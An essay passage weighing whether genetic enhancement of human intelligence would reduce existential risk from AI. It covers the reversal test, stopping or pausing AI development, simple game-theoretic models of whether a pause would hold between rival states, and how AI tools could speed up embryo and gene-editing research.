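Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check for bias toward the status quo. Under this test, anyone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should either accept that lowering it would be good or explain why the present level is best. Benson-Tilsen argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI and that it is implausible that the present level is ideal. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the danger.

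His first answer is less obvious than it looks, because a less intelligent humanity would develop AI more slowly. In his pessimistic essay, Benson-Tilsen assumes that any research that brings AGI closer is harmful, and someone who accepted that could reasonably say that a less intelligent world would be safer from AI. Hardly anyone would choose such a world, since it would also be worse at curing diseases and preventing famines, but he uses the test only to judge the danger from AI.

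He also gives a reason why the present level of intelligence might be special. Courts, schools and regulators have adapted to people as they are now, and a fast change could disrupt them. Unusually able people might be harder to persuade, supervise or catch lying. This argument counts much more against enhancing people quickly than against enhancing them at all. The rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century did not wreck rich countries' institutions.

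The test also assumes that everyone's intelligence changes together. In a race, intelligence would rise in one country first, and a person could want everyone to be smarter but fear a world in which only a rival country was.

### Able people who ignore the danger

One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 7.5 million people have an IQ above 145 (revised down from 11 million) and pointed out that almost none of them were trying to reduce the danger from AI, not even the mathematician Terence Tao. Ten years earlier, most of them might not have thought about it, but the reader believed this no longer explained their inaction and concluded that strategic judgment has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement could create harder strategic problems without producing many people able to solve them.

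Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic judgment, like wisdom or the ability to organize large groups, requires high intelligence and other rare traits that nobody has yet identified. Extra IQ helps people with those traits a lot, while others can partly compensate for lacking them if they have much more IQ and a culture with the right ideas. He still expects enhancement to be very valuable. Because the other traits matter too, he thinks how enhanced children grow up is also important.

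A rough calculation shows how much depends on those other traits. Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI safety and, generously, that all of them have IQs above 145. That is about one in 3,700 of the 11 million people above that level. An American program that raised 1% of each cohort by 45 points would produce about 18,000 people above 145 a year. At the same rate, about five of them would go into AI safety each year. Five extraordinary people could have a disproportionate effect, but AI companies would be recruiting from the same 18,000 and could pay more.

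Wei Dai, a computer scientist who published one of the first designs for a cryptocurrency, reached a similar conclusion by trying to explain some of Dai's own unusually early insights. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai gives much of the credit to a habit of self-doubt, learned in cryptography, and to having no employer to please. Dai suspects that overconfidence and institutional pressure can delay important ideas by years or decades, even among people with much higher IQs. Dai's "plan A" is still to stop AI and raise human intelligence, but genetic enhancement might not be enough without a way to reduce those influences.

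In the discussion that followed, a participant who works on germline engineering thought that five more IQ points for everyone would make the world slightly saner, but doubted the value of creating a few babies with IQs above 160, because even if three out of four understood the need to cooperate, the fourth might join an AI company for the more exciting work. Benson-Tilsen wants to create such geniuses because he thinks alignment depends on them. Nobody has evidence to settle the disagreement, and a government trying to beat a rival would probably choose the geniuses anyway.

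### Stopping AI first

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development. They also support enhancing human researchers, and explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the book's website.

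They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels convincing. They compare these researchers to alchemists who believed they were about to turn lead into gold. People a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves, and might reach the point where an idea they expected to work did work.

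Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the shutdown must come first. Even a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. They could not beat the AI industry in a six-year race, because the industry would be building superintelligence without solving alignment. In their view, people who dislike enhancement can still support a shutdown now and argue later about whether governments should subsidize enhancement or ban it.

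They don't expect modestly enhanced people to turn against humanity, since such people would have ordinary human brains and emotions. They do take seriously the possibility that a small, brilliant group might seize power, but they think the risk would be manageable if its members were visibly altruistic, became smarter slowly, and worked in a well-designed institution.

An enhancement race would make all three conditions hard to meet. Competing governments would hurry, and they would probably prefer loyal scientists to altruistic ones. The argument therefore supports a careful program, perhaps run jointly by several countries, but gives little support to a race between states.

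### If governments paused AI

The kind of pause Yudkowsky and Soares want is still a long way off. The main proposals in late 2026, including Amodei's and Dean and Larsen's, would supervise or slow AI development, not stop it. The United States and China have started a dialogue on AI but have not agreed to halt its development.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks some of the problems AI raises may need a pause of several decades. A pause that long might have to come in stages. Some people would rather wait to pause until AI is good enough to help with the problems a pause is meant to solve. Dai answers that there can be more than one pause, and that an early one would create institutions and a precedent that make later ones easier.

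A long pause would make enhancement the main remaining contest in intelligence, because the children would have time to grow up. In the earlier example, a state needed to be more than 80% confident that AGI would not arrive before the benefits did, 25 years later. Suppose that a pause has a chance $k$ of collapsing each year, and that AGI follows soon after a collapse. The state should enhance only if

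$$(1-k)^{25} > 0.8$$

so $k$ must be below about 0.9% a year. If the gain over a rival were larger ($r = 8$ instead of 3), the state would need only 40% confidence, and $k$ could be as high as 3.6%. For comparison, the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses lasted 30 years, from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. One collapse in 30 years suggests a rate of about 3.3%. A doubtful pause would therefore do little to start an enhancement race, but one that governments trusted might start it in earnest.

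Money could then arrive quickly. In 2026 the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on a grant round that included human intelligence, according to Benson-Tilsen's *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026). One participant in the discussion of his pessimistic essay guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could produce strong embryo methods in five to ten years. One percent of what America's largest technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year is nearly seven times the larger sum. If the participant's guess is right, the first children from a program begun in 2027 would reach adulthood in the 2050s. Another participant expected about 50 years, because one lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried for larger gains.

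A government that only wanted smarter citizens could start with something much cheaper, such as reducing lead poisoning. A reader commenting on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* claimed that a charity that fights lead poisoning raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be fantastic if true, but that the same lead can be removed only once.

### Whether the pause would hold

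A state that expected to fall behind in enhancement would have a reason to break the pause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rivals divide a prize of 100 for as long as the pause lasts. If it breaks, they race to AGI. With probability $x$ the AGI destroys both, and otherwise each has an even chance of taking the whole prize. Racing is therefore worth $50(1-x)$ to each state. One that expects a share $s$ under the pause does better by keeping it if

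$$x > 1 - \frac{s}{50}$$

| Share the state expects if the pause holds | Risk of disaster above which it keeps the pause |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% |
| 45 | 10% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 20 | 60% |

Two equal states should keep the pause even if the risk of disaster is tiny. But a state that expected a rival's enhanced generation to reduce its share to 30 would break the pause unless it put the risk above 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk so high that no gap in the table would justify a race. Most governments would presumably put it lower. The state that was behind would also have to act before the rival's enhanced children grew up, because as adults they could help the rival win the AI race too.

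The enhanced generation could also weaken the AI pause. Better training methods already reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If the pause limited only data centers, its theorists could keep improving these methods until a forbidden training run was too small for inspectors to notice.

In another comment under *New cause area*, a reader expected that if Bulgaria embraced enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct group. That argument is stronger within a country than between countries, because a border already separates Bulgarians from Romanians.

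Sharing the methods would remove much of the danger. Benson-Tilsen's warning about regimes hurrying toward AGI applies to rivals that keep enhancement to themselves. If an AI treaty also gave every member access to the same embryo methods, each could expect a share near 50 and would have little reason to break the pause. Enhancement might also help the pause last. Governments would find it hard to forbid a valuable technology forever without some prospect of using it safely, and Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause needs an "out" in the long run. Smarter advisers might also convince leaders that AGI was more dangerous than they had thought, though the first enhanced advisers would take office decades after the treaty began.

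### What AI could do for biology

AI is already speeding up some of the research that enhancement depends on. Drexel's article in The New Atlantis describes Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and Nvidia trained on almost nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. It can help predict which of a person's mutations are likely to cause disease and write new DNA sequences. Biologists also use AI to design gene-editing proteins that make fewer cuts in the wrong place. Drexel expects the main route to designer babies to combine laboratory-made eggs with AI that is better at reading embryos' genomes.

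AI may help less with predicting intelligence than this suggests, because a better model can make fuller use of data on people's DNA and test results but can't replace that data. AI could help more with gene editing, where researchers need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, and with growing eggs from ordinary cells, where experiments can be done in weeks or months.

If AI made the research ten times faster, the 15 to 30 years that Millidge allows for developing the enhancement technology would shrink to 1.5 to 3 years. The enhanced children would still need two decades or more to grow up and start making discoveries.

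Treatments for adults would avoid this wait, so AI could speed them up much more. Drexel expects doctors to prefer gene therapy on patients' body cells to embryo editing, because it is safer and helps people who are already ill. He asks whether doctors would stop at treating illness once they could improve healthy people's cognition.

An AI able to do 30 years of biology in three would probably also be close to replacing human researchers, which would leave enhanced children with little to contribute. The main exception is a world that stops general AI but keeps specialized tools for biology. Yudkowsky and Soares think carefully targeted AI of this kind might speed up enhancement. A treaty could easily allow it, even by accident. Nvidia and the Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on just over 2,000 H100 chips for several months. By the earlier arithmetic, that is roughly $10^{25}$ operations at most,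 the level that Anthropic recommends as a threshold for regulation. Drexel notes that American export controls on chips do little to hold back China's work on genomic AI. A pause on general AI that relied on limiting computing power would probably do little to hold back such work either, so the enhancement race could speed up during the pause.
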